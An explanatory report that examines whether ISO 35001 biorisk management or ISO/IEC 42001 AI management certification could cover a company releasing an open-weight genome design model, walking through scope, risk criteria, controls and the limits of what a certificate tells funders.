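# ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 35001: could either certify the developer of a biological design model?

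## What are a management-system standard and a biological design model?

A management-system standard sets out how an organisation should manage some aspect of its work, such as product quality or staff safety. Two of these standards are relevant to companies that train AI models to design biological sequences. *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (ISO 35001, 2019) sets requirements for managing the risks of hazardous biological materials. *Information technology* (ISO/IEC 42001, 2023) sets requirements for managing artificial intelligence. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets standards for electrical technology, and the two bodies publish some standards jointly.

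An organisation can obtain a certificate that it meets either standard. If the developer of a biological design model presents such a certificate to a funder, customer or regulator, the recipient has to decide what it implies about the model's safety. That depends first on what kind of document a management-system standard is.

### Management systems and products

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct its work on a given matter. It includes the organisation's structure, roles and responsibilities, and planning. A management-system standard lists what such a system must contain, so assessors examine the organisation.

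Product standards apply to the thing an organisation makes. ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives the example of fire extinguishers, which need regular inspection to ensure they are safe to use. The inspector checks whether the extinguisher meets fixed criteria. An auditor who examines the manufacturer's management system instead looks for evidence that the company has a process for finding faults, that somebody is responsible for it, and that there are records of what happened when a fault turned up.

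Management-system standards deliberately leave out product requirements. The drafting rules that ISO/IEC (2021) published for them forbid committees to include product specifications, test methods or performance levels (explained as the "setting of limits"). A committee therefore could not write into ISO/IEC 42001 that a genome model must score below some threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities. Under the same rules, a standard should suit organisations of every size and in all relevant sectors, which would be difficult if it set fixed limits for particular products. ISO 35001 appeared two years before that edition of the rules, but it too covers a process, in this case for identifying, assessing, controlling and monitoring risks.

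The system and the product are still linked, and the clearest account of how concerns ISO 9001, the widely used standard for quality management. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, from ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, which was an association of the bodies that oversee certifiers), says that customers of a certified company can expect products that consistently meet the customer's requirements and the law's. It also warns that the certificate does not mean the product itself is certified. The link therefore depends on what customers and the law require. Fire extinguishers have many such requirements. If neither the customer nor the country's law has set a safety requirement for a genome model, the developer's certification gives the customer much less.

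### The cycle and the common clauses

Management systems follow a repeating cycle called plan-do-check-act, or PDCA. As ISO 35001 describes it, the organisation sets objectives and the processes needed to reach them, carries out those processes, measures the results against its policy and objectives, and acts to improve whatever fell short. A laboratory with too many needle injuries might aim to halve them and write a new disposal procedure (plan), train its staff and start using the procedure (do), count the injuries over the next six months (check) and, if the number has hardly fallen, change the procedure or buy different bins (act).

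In the "check" step, an organisation measures its performance against its own targets. A laboratory that aimed to cut injuries by 5% could complete every step of the cycle correctly and still have many injuries.

Both standards also follow the harmonised structure, the common clause order and core wording that ISO prescribes for its management-system standards. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. According to *Definition of High Level Structure*, an explainer from the certification body DQS, clauses 4 to 10 are the ones that matter for certification, and they contain the PDCA cycle. Each committee adds text for its own subject.

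| Clause | Common title | Specific to ISO 35001 | Specific to ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context of the organisation | Scope of the biorisk management system | Purpose of the AI systems and the organisation's role towards them |
| 5 | Leadership | Biorisk management committee and advisor | AI policy |
| 6 | Planning | Identification of hazards and threats, risk assessment, mitigation | AI risk assessment, risk treatment, AI system impact assessment |
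| 7 | Support | Worker health programme, personnel reliability, control of suppliers | Little beyond the common headings |
| 8 | Operation | Inventory of biological materials, protective equipment, decontamination, transport | Carrying out the assessments and treatment planned under clause 6 |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Little beyond the common headings | Little beyond the common headings |
| 10 | Improvement | Corrective action after incidents | Little beyond the common headings |

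Because the standards share a common structure, an organisation can run one "integrated" management system that meets two or more of them, and an auditor can examine it in one visit. In principle, a company that both trains biological models and runs a laboratory could hold certificates to both standards through one system. But the standards differ widely in content, as the row for clause 8 shows. ISO 35001 covers laboratory matters such as freezers, gloves and waste, while ISO/IEC 42001 has the organisation repeat its risk work and lists possible controls in an annex.

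### Requirements, guidance and certificates

ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* sorts management-system standards into two types. Type A standards contain requirements, and an organisation can claim to conform to them. Type B standards contain only recommendations or supporting information, so an auditor has no requirements to check and no organisation can be certified against them. ISO lists both ISO 35001 and ISO/IEC 42001 as Type A.

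Much of the practical detail is in guidance documents. ISO's *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (2026) has 139 pages on how to carry out ISO 35001 and, according to its scope, adds no requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 refers its users to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on managing AI risk, but a certificate need not show how closely a developer followed that guidance.

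Certification is a third party's written assurance, after an audit, that a management system meets a standard's requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. Both definitions follow ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), which notes that such an assurance alone gives no legal guarantee. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Outside certification bodies issue them, and accreditation is optional for these bodies.

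### Models that design biology

A biological design model is an AI model trained on biological data that proposes or evaluates sequences, structures or organisms. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, for example, designs new proteins that bind to a chosen target molecule. The same company's AlphaFold 3 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, which lets a designer check whether a proposed protein is likely to fold as intended.

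Developers of genome models treat DNA as a language, according to *GenomeQA* (2026), a benchmark for how well AI models understand genome sequences. They train a model on billions of nucleotides, the chemical "letters" A, C, G and T, and then often add a smaller component for a particular task, such as finding the stretches of DNA that regulate genes. Many genome models learn by predicting the next letter from the letters before it. *D3LM* (2026) argues that this suits DNA poorly because regulatory relationships run in both directions along the sequence. Its own model learns by filling in hidden letters using the sequence on both sides. To generate a new sequence, it starts with blanks and fills them in over multiple steps.

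In either design, the same training lets the model both write new sequences and estimate how plausible existing ones are, which helps researchers interpret mutations. Evo 2, one of the best-known genome models, covers all domains of life. Researchers have also used genome language models to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *BEND 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for the capabilities that DNA design needs, cites both lines of work.

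Using a genome model is quite different from using a chatbot. Developers train a chatbot mostly on human writing, and it answers questions in ordinary language. A genome model takes in a sequence and returns a sequence or a score, which a user needs some training in biology to interpret. The concerns about them therefore differ. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots refuse dangerous biological requests, describes the concern about chatbots as lower barriers to dangerous knowledge, and the concern about biological models as help with designing new proteins and organisms, including pathogens. The distinction is becoming less clear. Some developers now join a genome model to a general language model, and evaluators have begun to measure how well chatbots operate protein design tools.

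The abilities that make these models useful also raise concern about misuse. What a model has learned about how proteins bind or how viruses infect their hosts can help someone design a treatment, but it might also help someone alter a pathogen. To cause harm, someone would need the skill and equipment to turn a sequence into physical material, so the harm would arise in a laboratory that the developer has probably never seen.

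There are many such tools, and most are easy to get. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Of 57 leading tools examined in detail, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. The review gives the same 61.5%, so both are probably describing one study. If so, the percentage represents about eight of thirteen tools, a small sample, and it depends on the analysts' judgement of what the tools could do, not on a count of actual misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3%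 had safeguards of any kind. Google DeepMind restricts AlphaProteo to selected researchers, while other developers let anyone download their models.

### The vocabulary of risk

The terms that both standards use are easiest to learn from a laboratory example. Suppose a hospital technician grows *Salmonella* from patients' samples. The bacterium can make her ill, but effective treatment exists, and the bacterium is unlikely to spread far from the laboratory.

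The culture in her dish is a *hazard*, a source or situation with the potential to cause harm. A *threat* is a potential cause of a harmful incident. In biosecurity, the word means people with the motive, means and opportunity to cause harm, such as a colleague with a grudge and a key to the refrigerator. ISO 35001 and ISO/IEC 42001 both define *risk* as the "effect of uncertainty". In practice, people express it by combining how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be, for instance the chance that the technician breathes in droplets from the culture and is ill for a week.

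Before work starts, the laboratory needs *risk criteria*, the terms by which it separates acceptable from unacceptable risks. It might allow a procedure if infection is unlikely and treatable, but forbid anything that could infect people outside the building. The laboratory then plans *mitigation*, the measures that reduce a risk. (ISO/IEC 42001 has a wider term, "risk treatment".) The technician works in a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that filters the air it discharges, and the laboratory locks the refrigerator and keeps count of its samples. These measures can fail. Filters clog and people prop doors open, and ISO/IEC 42001 notes that a control may not always have its intended effect. The risk left after mitigation is the *residual risk*, and somebody has to decide whether the laboratory can accept it.

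The technician's case is easy in several respects. Everyone knows what the hazard is and roughly how dangerous it is, because doctors have treated the infection for generations. The hazard is also in one room. If the cabinet turns out to be faulty, the laboratory can stop work that afternoon.

### A company without a laboratory

Suppose a company of 40 people has trained a genome design model that can score DNA sequences and propose new ones. The company has no laboratory and keeps no biological samples, so other people would have to make and test anything the model proposes. It plans to publish the model's weights (the numerical parameters set during training) so that anyone can run and alter the model. One of its funders has asked whether the company holds a certificate for how it manages risk.

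Every term in the vocabulary is harder to apply to this company. The hazard could be the model, a sequence that the model might produce, or an organism that a stranger might build from that sequence. The company does not know who might misuse the model, and it still will not know after release. It also lacks generations of medical experience from which to estimate how likely harm is.

Publishing a model's weights also limits what the PDCA cycle can correct. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of what AI agents can do in biology, says open-weight models need especially careful safeguards because nobody can recall the weights or control who has access to them. If the company discovers a dangerous capability six months after release, it can correct its procedures and its next model, but not the copies already on other people's computers. Most of the important risk decisions therefore come before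 the first release, in a single pass through the "plan" step.

By its stated scope, ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation, of any size, that provides or uses products or services involving AI, which includes the company. ISO 35001 deals with biological harm, but it covers organisations that work with, store, transport or dispose of hazardous biological materials, and the company has none.

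## What does ISO 35001 require, and does it reach a developer with no laboratory?

ISO 35001 grew out of CWA 15793, *Laboratory biorisk management standard* (2008), which an international group of experts drew up in 2007. It was a "workshop agreement" of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), meaning a document that interested parties write together. It dealt with *biorisk*, a term that covers both *biosafety* (preventing accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release) and *biosecurity* (protecting those agents against theft, misuse and deliberate release).

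### From workshop agreement to international standard

A workshop agreement needs much less consensus than a full standard. KANBrief (2009), the newsletter of Germany's commission for occupational safety in standardisation, explained that the participants decide when the text is ready and that public consultation is optional. German workplace-safety representatives and people from industry and universities rejected CWA 15793 because European and national law already governed the safety of laboratory workers. They could not stop its publication, but according to KANBrief their objections kept its content very general.

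The second version, CEN's *Laboratory biorisk management* (2011), renewed the agreement for three years without technical changes. The participants only replaced the word "standard" with "CWA" or "Agreement" where appropriate, at the request of CEN's national members. By CEN's count, 76 people from 24 countries and territories had helped develop the agreement, along with the World Health Organization.

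ISO first tried to adopt the 2011 agreement through a project titled *Laboratory biorisk management system*, which copied the agreement's scope almost word for word. ISO deleted that project in May 2016. In November 2019, ISO published ISO 35001, which it describes as based on the 2011 agreement.

### Why there is no list of agents

Many laboratory rules sort organisms into risk groups according to how severe a disease they cause and how easily it spreads, and attach precautions to each group. ISO's 2026 guidance describes four groups, ranging from Group 1, microorganisms that are unlikely to cause disease, to Group 4, pathogens that usually cause serious disease, spread readily between individuals and usually have no effective treatment.

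CWA 15793 does not use risk groups or fixed laboratory safety levels, although a laboratory can use them alongside it. CEN wanted requirements that would suit organisations of any size handling any biological agent or toxin. A fixed list would have made that difficult, partly because an organism's risk group varies by country, depending on conditions such as whether treatment is available. A risk group also leaves out much about the work itself. Growing litres of a bacterium is riskier than testing a swab for it, and CEN lists a change in the volume of work as a reason to reassess the risk. The German objections were probably another reason to keep the text general, since that made it less likely to contradict national law.

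The disadvantage is that an auditor has less to check. With a list, the auditor can look up the organism and see whether the laboratory has taken the prescribed precautions. Under CEN's approach, the organisation has to show that its own procedures are appropriate and validated, and the auditor has to judge whether it has.

A risk-based method is attractive for AI-designed biology because a model may propose a sequence that is on no existing list. A method that starts from the proposed work and its hazards could still deal with that sequence, provided the standard applies to the organisation.

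### The people in charge

ISO charges for the text of clauses 4 to 10 of ISO 35001, which contain the requirements, and makes only the clause titles free. The 2011 CEN agreement covers the same matters and is free in full, so it is the best public guide to what those clauses contain. The requirements and recommendations attributed to CEN below come from that agreement, and the wording of ISO 35001, published in 2019, may differ.

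Clause 5.3 of ISO 35001 names five roles: top management, senior management, a biorisk management committee, a biorisk management advisor and scientific management. Under CEN's rules, top management takes ultimate responsibility and provides the resources. A senior manager oversees the system and reports to top management. CEN recommends that this manager be able to allocate money and staff independently of the pressure to get the research done.

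The committee reviews biorisk questions independently of the people doing the work. It needs written terms of reference, a senior chair and a suitable range of expertise, and it must record the issues it discusses and follow up on the actions it assigns. CEN recommends that it also approve proposals for new work. Scientific managers plan and supervise the work, and they must make sure that risk assessments have been carried out, reviewed and approved.

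The advisor, whom many laboratories call a biological safety officer, reports directly to the senior manager, must be independent of the people running the research programme and has the authority to stop work.

An AI company could adopt most of this structure with few changes. CEN lets one person hold several roles in a small organisation, which would suit the company of 40 people, but the head of model training could not also be the advisor. An advisor with authority to stop work could delay a model's release the evening before it was due. CEN expects the advisor to have expertise in the biohazards the organisation encounters, so the company would need someone who understood both the model and the biology.

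### Planning the work

Clause 6.1 of ISO 35001 has four parts: hazard and/or threat identification and analysis (6.1.1), risk assessment (6.1.2), risk mitigation (6.1.3) and performance evaluation (6.1.4). Suppose the hospital laboratory that grows *Salmonella* now wants to study a strain that resists the usual antibiotics.

The laboratory first has to identify and document the hazards of the proposed work. CEN recommends doing this before problems arise, and again whenever the laboratory introduces a new agent. A hazard can be a material such as the resistant strain, an activity such as pipetting, or a situation such as a fire. CEN recommends drawing on the whole team's experience, records of earlier accidents and information about the organism, and consulting outside experts where the laboratory lacks the knowledge. The record should be detailed enough for others to review. The title of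 ISO's clause also includes threats, so the laboratory would also consider who might want to steal the strain.

The laboratory next assesses the risk. CEN requires "suitable methodologies" for assessing and recording risks but lets the laboratory choose them. One common method is a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against consequences. The laboratory might find that infection is no more likely with the resistant strain than with the old one, but that the consequences are worse because treatment could fail. It then judges the result against its own risk criteria. In CEN's flowchart, work with an acceptable risk goes ahead under monitoring. Otherwise the laboratory prepares a plan to control the risk, carries it out and reviews whether it was adequate.

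For mitigation, CEN recommends considering several kinds of measure:

- eliminating the work altogether
- substituting a safer organism or activity
- isolating the hazard
- installing engineering controls, such as a safety cabinet
- changing administrative rules
- relying on personal protective equipment.

The laboratory might find that it does not need the resistant strain because an ordinary one would answer the same research question. Whatever it chooses, it must assign the actions to named people and set deadlines. It must also have documented procedures for monitoring whether the measures work, which is the subject of ISO's fourth part.

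Much of this detail is advice. On hazard identification, CEN requires only that the organisation identify and document the hazards of proposed work. The list of information sources, the risk matrix and the order of controls are in notes, which CEN states are not requirements. An organisation should consider the recommendations, but it can conform without following every one.

### Running the laboratory and correcting mistakes

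Clause 8 contains the laboratory rules, including those on physical security, good microbiological technique and emergency planning. CEN's version requires an accurate, current inventory of biological agents, records of transfers in and out, and measures to keep quantities small. Staff must be competent in microbiological technique. The laboratory must choose effective disinfection methods, and CEN recommends having data showing that they work on its agents under the conditions in its building.

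Some of these rules concern problems that a model developer would recognise. Before sending out a sample, CEN recommends checking that the request comes from an approved facility with a legitimate reason. Its suggested emergency scenarios include unexpected virulence, in which an organism that staff believed harmless turns out to be dangerous. A laboratory that builds newly designed organisms should plan for that. But both precautions apply to a physical sample or organism that the laboratory controls.

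Clause 9 covers monitoring, internal audit and management review. Internal auditors check the organisation's work against its own plans and the standard's requirements, and managers review the results. CEN recommends analysing performance data at least once a year, or more often if the risks justify it.

Clause 10 covers incidents, failures to meet requirements ("nonconformities") and corrective action. CEN defines an incident as an event with the potential to cause harm, so a near miss counts. If a technician drops a sealed tube and it does not break, the laboratory should still ask why she dropped it. CEN requires action against the cause of a failure so that it does not happen again. If the rack was too high, for example, the laboratory should lower it, not just remind her to be careful.

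This part of the cycle works only if the organisation learns about its incidents. A laboratory can usually discover a spill or a missing vial on its own premises, but the developer of an open-weight model might never hear that somebody had used it to design a pathogen.

### The scope, word by word

The scope of ISO 35001 begins broadly, with any laboratory "or other organization". ISO defines an organisation to include companies, charities and sole traders, so a software company counts as one. The scope expressly excludes laboratories that test food or animal feed for microorganisms and toxins, and the management of risks from genetically modified crops in agriculture. It doesn't mention software or AI.

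The organisation must also work with, store, transport or dispose of hazardous biological materials. "Works with" is the loosest of these terms, and in its everyday sense it covers a company that trains a model on viral genomes. But ISO's 2026 guidance suggests a narrower meaning. Its introduction restates the scope with "handling" in place of "works with", and downloading a virus's sequence does not involve handling the virus.

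The definition of biological material makes the narrow reading very hard to avoid. Material must consist of, contain or possibly contain biological agents or their harmful products, such as toxins. A biological agent is a microbiological entity that can replicate or transfer genetic material and may be able to cause infection or other adverse effects. The definition includes engineered agents, and a note adds that these can be "synthetically derived". A virus built from a model's design would therefore count, but the file containing its sequence would not, because the file cannot infect anyone or copy itself inside a cell.

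Some cases between the file and the virus are unclear. A short piece of synthetic DNA in a tube may be harmless, while a complete viral genome may be enough to produce a virus in the right cells. ISO's definition of toxins also includes substances that result from biotechnology, so a newly designed toxic protein would probably count once a laboratory had produced it. These cases matter to anyone who orders DNA, but they all involve something physical.

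The definition of biorisk requires biological material as the source of harm, but a computational developer's model could still contribute to a biorisk. If a stranger uses a published model to design a pathogen, makes it and infects people, the pathogen is the biological material that causes the harm. ISO's note on the definition also lists misuse among the possible causes. The developer is outside the standard because it does none of the four activities in the scope.

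### Three kinds of developer

The result depends on where the physical work happens.

| Developer | Does ISO 35001 apply? | What its system would cover | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely computational | No | No biological materials | The model, its outputs and its users |
| Has its own laboratory | Yes, for the laboratory work | Materials on site, including organisms built from the model's designs | Designs that other people build |
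| Contracts out synthesis | Yes if it receives hazardous material, otherwise debatable | The company's own orders and its choice of contractor | Designs that other people order or build |

A purely computational company could still use the standard's methods, and might even seek certification. Under CEN's agreement, an organisation could exclude requirements that could not apply to it, as long as it justified the exclusions and they did not weaken its control of biorisk. The company could justify excluding most of clause 8 in this way. Its inventory would list no materials, but it could still show an auditor that the inventory was accurate and current. A careful certification body would probably refuse to certify the company. If one agreed, the certificate would cover the control of materials that the company does not have.

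ISO 35001 clearly covers a developer with its own laboratory. If the model designs a new bacteriophage and the laboratory plans to build it, the laboratory has to identify the hazards of that work before it starts. But this assessment covers only the few designs that the company intends to make, and outside users may ask the model for very different ones.

ISO's definition also lets a company limit its management system to specific functions or sections, in which case "top management" means the people who run those parts. A developer could therefore certify its laboratory but not the team that trains and releases the model, and a funder who saw only the company's name on the certificate could easily assume that it covered both.

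Contracted synthesis is harder to classify. The company might email sequences to a contractor that makes and tests them and returns only data, so the company never handles the material itself. ISO's 2026 guidance defines an outsourced service provider as an outside organisation that performs part of an organisation's function or process. In a note to that definition, ISO says the provider is outside the management system but the outsourced function is within it. On that view, making the sequences remains part of the company's process, and the company should manage the risk.

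But this definition assumes that the organisation already has a biorisk management system, and guidance that sets no requirements cannot bring in a company that the scope leaves out. The sensible reading is probably that a company that chooses to set up a system remains responsible for dangerous work it outsources, while a company that never handles hazardous material has no clear obligation to set one up. If the contractor ships hazardous samples back, the company is clearly within scope because it then stores them.

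If such a system did apply, it would also cover the company's choice of contractors. ISO 35001 has a clause on the control of suppliers (7.8), and CEN's equivalent requires an organisation to select suppliers for their ability to meet the agreement's requirements. The company might ask whether a synthesis firm screens its orders for dangerous sequences. It has no such control over people who download the model's weights, who are neither its suppliers nor its contractors.

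### The case for a wider reading

Some of the text in ISO 35001 could support the argument that it covers the model itself. Its definitions of biorisk and biosecurity both include misuse. A capable model might also supply some of the means that make a person a threat under the standard's definition. The definition of physical security includes information, along with biological materials and equipment, among the assets an organisation should safeguard.

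Clause 7.5.4, on information security, offers the most support for applying ISO 35001 to a developer with no laboratory. CEN's equivalent requires a policy and procedure for identifying sensitive information, and a review and approval process to control access to it. According to the accompanying note, information generated by a laboratory "can be as valuable and/or dangerous" as the agents it stores. Model weights are information, so if a developer treated them as sensitive, the clause would seem to require somebody to review and approve each decision about who could have them, including a decision to publish them.

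This argument does not bring the computational developer under ISO 35001. Clause 7.5.4 binds only organisations within the standard's scope, and this company is outside it. The references to misuse do not bring it in either, because ISO defines biosecurity as practices that reduce the misuse of biological materials. Misuse of a model would meet that definition only once somebody had biological material to misuse.

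The wider reading is more persuasive for a developer with a laboratory, because the standard already applies to the company and its model may have been trained on the laboratory's data. An auditor could reasonably ask whether the company had considered the model's weights as sensitive information. ISO's 2026 guidance gives some support for this question, since it defines an insider threat as someone whose authorised access could harm, among other things, the organisation's information, networks or systems.

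Even here, the clause fits theft much better than publication. To prevent "unauthorized release", CEN's note suggests firewalls, encryption, rules for laptops and the thorough destruction of paper files. Elsewhere CEN gives the location of a pathogen freezer as an example of sensitive information. A company that publishes its weights has authorised the release itself. It could review the release, approve it and record the decision, and an auditor would have no biological test in CEN's wording for finding that decision wrong.

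### The 2026 guidance and the revision

ISO published ISO/TS 7446, its guidance on implementing ISO 35001, in January 2026. The guidance has the same scope as ISO 35001 and draws on an expired 2012 CEN guide to implementing CWA 15793. It covers information security in about two pages. Its seven annexes cover topics such as identifying biorisks, selecting controls, designing buildings and training staff. The last annex covers enhanced measures for high-risk activities, which the guidance describes as especially necessary where an exposure or release could be catastrophic.

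ISO 35001 is now under revision. ISO registered the project on 28 November 2025 and assigned it to its working group on laboratory biorisk management. ABSA International (2026), a biosafety association whose members helped to write the guidance, reports that the group first met on 20 March 2026. It expects the new edition by November 2028 at the latest. The only amendment to the 2019 text so far, published in February 2024, concerns climate action.

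The scope that ISO lists for the revision repeats the 2019 scope and does not mention digital sequences, AI or dual-use information (information that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes). The 2019 edition mentions dual use in a note to its definition of a biological agent, but there the phrase refers to microorganisms. The unchanged scope is weak evidence of what the group will decide, because the listing dates from the project's registration and ISO may have carried the old wording over.

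## What do ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 require of an AI developer?

ISO/IEC 42001 covers a developer with no laboratory. It sets requirements for how an organisation plans, runs and checks its work on AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 is the accompanying guidance on risk.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reprints the exact wording of the international standard. Europe adopted the standard in 2026. According to the British Standards Institution's product page, *Artificial intelligence management system* (2026), the European edition has the same requirements as the 2023 original, so a certificate that cites 2026 is no stricter than one that cites 2023.

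### Who the standard covers

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation, "regardless of size, type and nature", that provides or uses products or services that use AI systems. The company of 40 people plans to provide a genome model to the public, so it falls within the scope. Publishing a file of weights for free probably still counts as providing a product or service, because the scope doesn't mention payment and ISO/IEC's definition of an organisation includes charities. Clause 4.1 also lists AI developers, designers and testers among the roles an organisation might have.

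Under clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, the company decides what its management system covers and documents that scope, taking into account its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties. The standard does not require it to include every AI system. A developer could conceivably include a customer-support chatbot and leave out the genome model, so the funder should read the scope statement as well as the certificate.

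The company must also identify its interested parties. ISO/IEC's definition covers anyone who can affect a decision or be affected by it, which would include the funder, the model's users and members of the public whom a misused model could harm. The company then determines what these parties require and which of those requirements its management system will address.

This gives an outsider a way to add biology to the system. Suppose the grant agreement obliges the company to test whether its model can design viruses that infect humans. ISO/IEC lists contractual obligations among the circumstances an organisation may need to consider, and the company's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. An auditor could then ask to see the test. Without such an agreement or a law to the same effect, clauses 4 to 10 contain no biological subject for the auditor to raise. (They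 do contain climate change, which every organisation has to consider and either accept or dismiss as a relevant issue.)

### Setting the risk criteria

Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to establish and maintain AI risk criteria that help it distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess and treat risks, and assess their impacts. The organisation decides what the criteria are.

The company might decide to publish a model only if outside virologists find it no better than existing free tools at designing changes that help a virus infect human cells. Another developer might accept any risk that similar published models already pose. The first criterion requires expert testing and could block a release, while the second would allow almost any model once a competitor had published something comparable. Both could satisfy the clause because both separate acceptable from unacceptable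 risks. A promise to "act responsibly" probably could not, because nobody could use it to tell which risks are acceptable.

An auditor can therefore check that the criteria exist and are usable, and that staff apply them. But clause 6.1.1 gives the auditor no reason to prefer the virologists' test to the comparison with competitors.

The clause requires the organisation to determine its risks according to the AI system's domain and application context, its intended use and the wider circumstances identified under clause 4.1. A genome model's domain is biology, so a risk register (the company's list of risks) that covered only privacy and software faults would be hard to defend.

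A note to the clause makes the organisation responsible for first adopting a view of risk that suits its context. It allows, but does not require, the organisation to borrow definitions from the sector in which people will use the system. The company could therefore adopt the definition of biorisk in ISO 35001, even though that standard does not apply to a company with no biological materials.

### Assessing consequences and likelihood

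Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer to define a process for identifying, analysing and evaluating AI risks. For example, the developer might consider the risk that a stranger uses its model to make a virus more transmissible.

The company must first assess the potential consequences of a risk for itself, for individuals and for societies. For example, the company might lose its funding, some people might fall ill, and in the worst case a country might face an epidemic. The company then assesses the "realistic likelihood" of the risk, "where applicable". Finally, it determines a level of risk, compares that level with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

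Likelihood is hard to estimate because there is no record of similar events to calculate a frequency from. A cautious developer might decide that likelihood is not applicable and rank the risk by its consequences alone, while a less cautious one might reason that a realistic likelihood is close to zero. ISO/IEC's wording allows either approach.

The method of combining consequences and likelihood also matters, and ISO/IEC does not prescribe one. If the company scores each from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, an epidemic that it considers very unlikely scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a formatting error that annoys users every week scores 1 × 5 = 5. The company would need a further rule to tell the two risks apart, such as treating every risk with a consequence score of 5.

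ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. Suppose the company multiplies likelihood by a severity score of 5. If one biologist rates the likelihood of misuse as 1 and another rates it as 3, the level of risk triples from 5 to 15. The company would need written definitions of each score, and probably more than one assessor. Comparable results would let it see whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's.

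Validity is harder to achieve, because a process can consistently give the wrong answer. If the company tested its model only on harmless bacteria, it would get a reassuring result every time and learn nothing about human viruses. An auditor could object that such a process cannot produce valid results, but only if they knew enough biology to see that the bacteria were a poor substitute.

Clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to determine what competence its staff need if their work affects its AI performance, and to keep evidence that they have it. A developer whose risk assessors were all software engineers would have to explain why that was enough. This would be easier than justifying a departure from a fixed rule, though, because the standard leaves the developer to decide what competence is needed.

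### Risks to the company's own objectives

Clause 6.1.2 creates a further problem because it defines the risks to be identified by reference to objectives that the organisation sets itself. The process has to identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving" the organisation's AI objectives. (A risk can aid an objective because ISO/IEC defines risk as any deviation from the expected, good or bad.) Under clause 6.2, the objectives must be consistent with the organisation's AI policy, take account of applicable requirements and, if practicable, be measurable.

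Suppose the company has three objectives: predicting the effects of mutations more accurately than its last model, publishing by June, and attracting 5,000 research users within a year. If a stranger used the model to alter a pathogen in September, that would not directly prevent the company from meeting any of them. An assessor who followed the wording literally could leave that risk off the list. The duty to assess consequences for individuals and societies would not cover the omitted risk, because it applies only to risks the company has already identified.

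If the company also had the objective that its model should give no material help to anyone making a pathogen, the September misuse would defeat that objective outright, and the assessor would have to consider it. Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 lists safety among the objectives an organisation might adopt, and describes it as the expectation that a system will not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. The annex is informative, so the company can leave safety out of its objectives without breaching a requirement.

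There are two good arguments against the literal reading. First, clause 6.1.1 separately requires the organisation to determine the risks it must address to "prevent or reduce undesired effects", and an epidemic is an undesired effect. Second, the organisation must carry out an AI system impact assessment, which covers effects on people outside it, and consider the results in its risk assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes the impact assessment as focused on external individuals and societies, and the risk assessment as concerned with the organisation and its own AI objectives. It recommends using the impact assessment to inform the risk assessment.

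These arguments make it hard for a developer to ignore misuse altogether. The focus on objectives probably has more effect on how much attention misuse gets. If 15 of a company's 20 risks threaten its release date, the staff who prepare the assessment will tend to know more about those 15.

### Choosing controls and writing the statement of applicability

Clause 6.1.3 covers *risk treatment*, meaning what the organisation does about the risks it has assessed. A *control* is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, from a company policy to a piece of software. The process runs as follows:

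1. Choose how to treat each risk, for example by changing the model or restricting who can use it.
2. Determine all the controls needed to carry out that choice.
3. Compare them with the controls in Annex A to check that nothing necessary is missing.
4. Identify any further controls that Annex A does not contain.
5. Consider the implementation guidance in Annex B.
6. Write a *statement of applicability*, which lists the necessary controls and justifies those included and excluded.
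7. Write a plan for the treatment.

Designated management then has to approve the plan and accept the residual risks.

Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups, which range from AI policies and data to relations with customers. Although the annex is "normative", meaning that it forms part of the requirements, and each control uses the word "shall", an organisation need not use all 38 and can design its own, as the annex explains at the start. The organisation must still compare its controls with those in the annex and justify its choices in writing.

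The company first works out what would reduce its risks, then checks Annex A for anything it has forgotten. Suppose it decides to remove the genomes of viruses that infect humans from its training data. Annex A has controls for documenting how the company selects and prepares data, but none on which biological sequences to leave out, so the company would add the removal to its statement as a control of its own.

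The company might justify excluding a control by explaining that its risk assessors found the control unnecessary, or that no external requirement calls for it. The first justification depends on what the assessors considered. If they never listed misuse as a risk, the company could exclude every control against misuse as unnecessary, consistently with its own records. An auditor who wanted to challenge the statement would have to go back to the list of risks, and perhaps to the objectives the company used to draw up that list.

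For an outsider, the statement of applicability is still one of the most useful documents the standard requires. According to a note in ISO/IEC's definition, it must reflect all the risks the organisation has identified and the controls it established to address them. A funder could check it for the word "pathogen" in a few minutes. However, clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", and the company would decide what was appropriate. It might reasonably withhold details that could help someone defeat a safeguard.

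### Repeating, auditing and correcting the work

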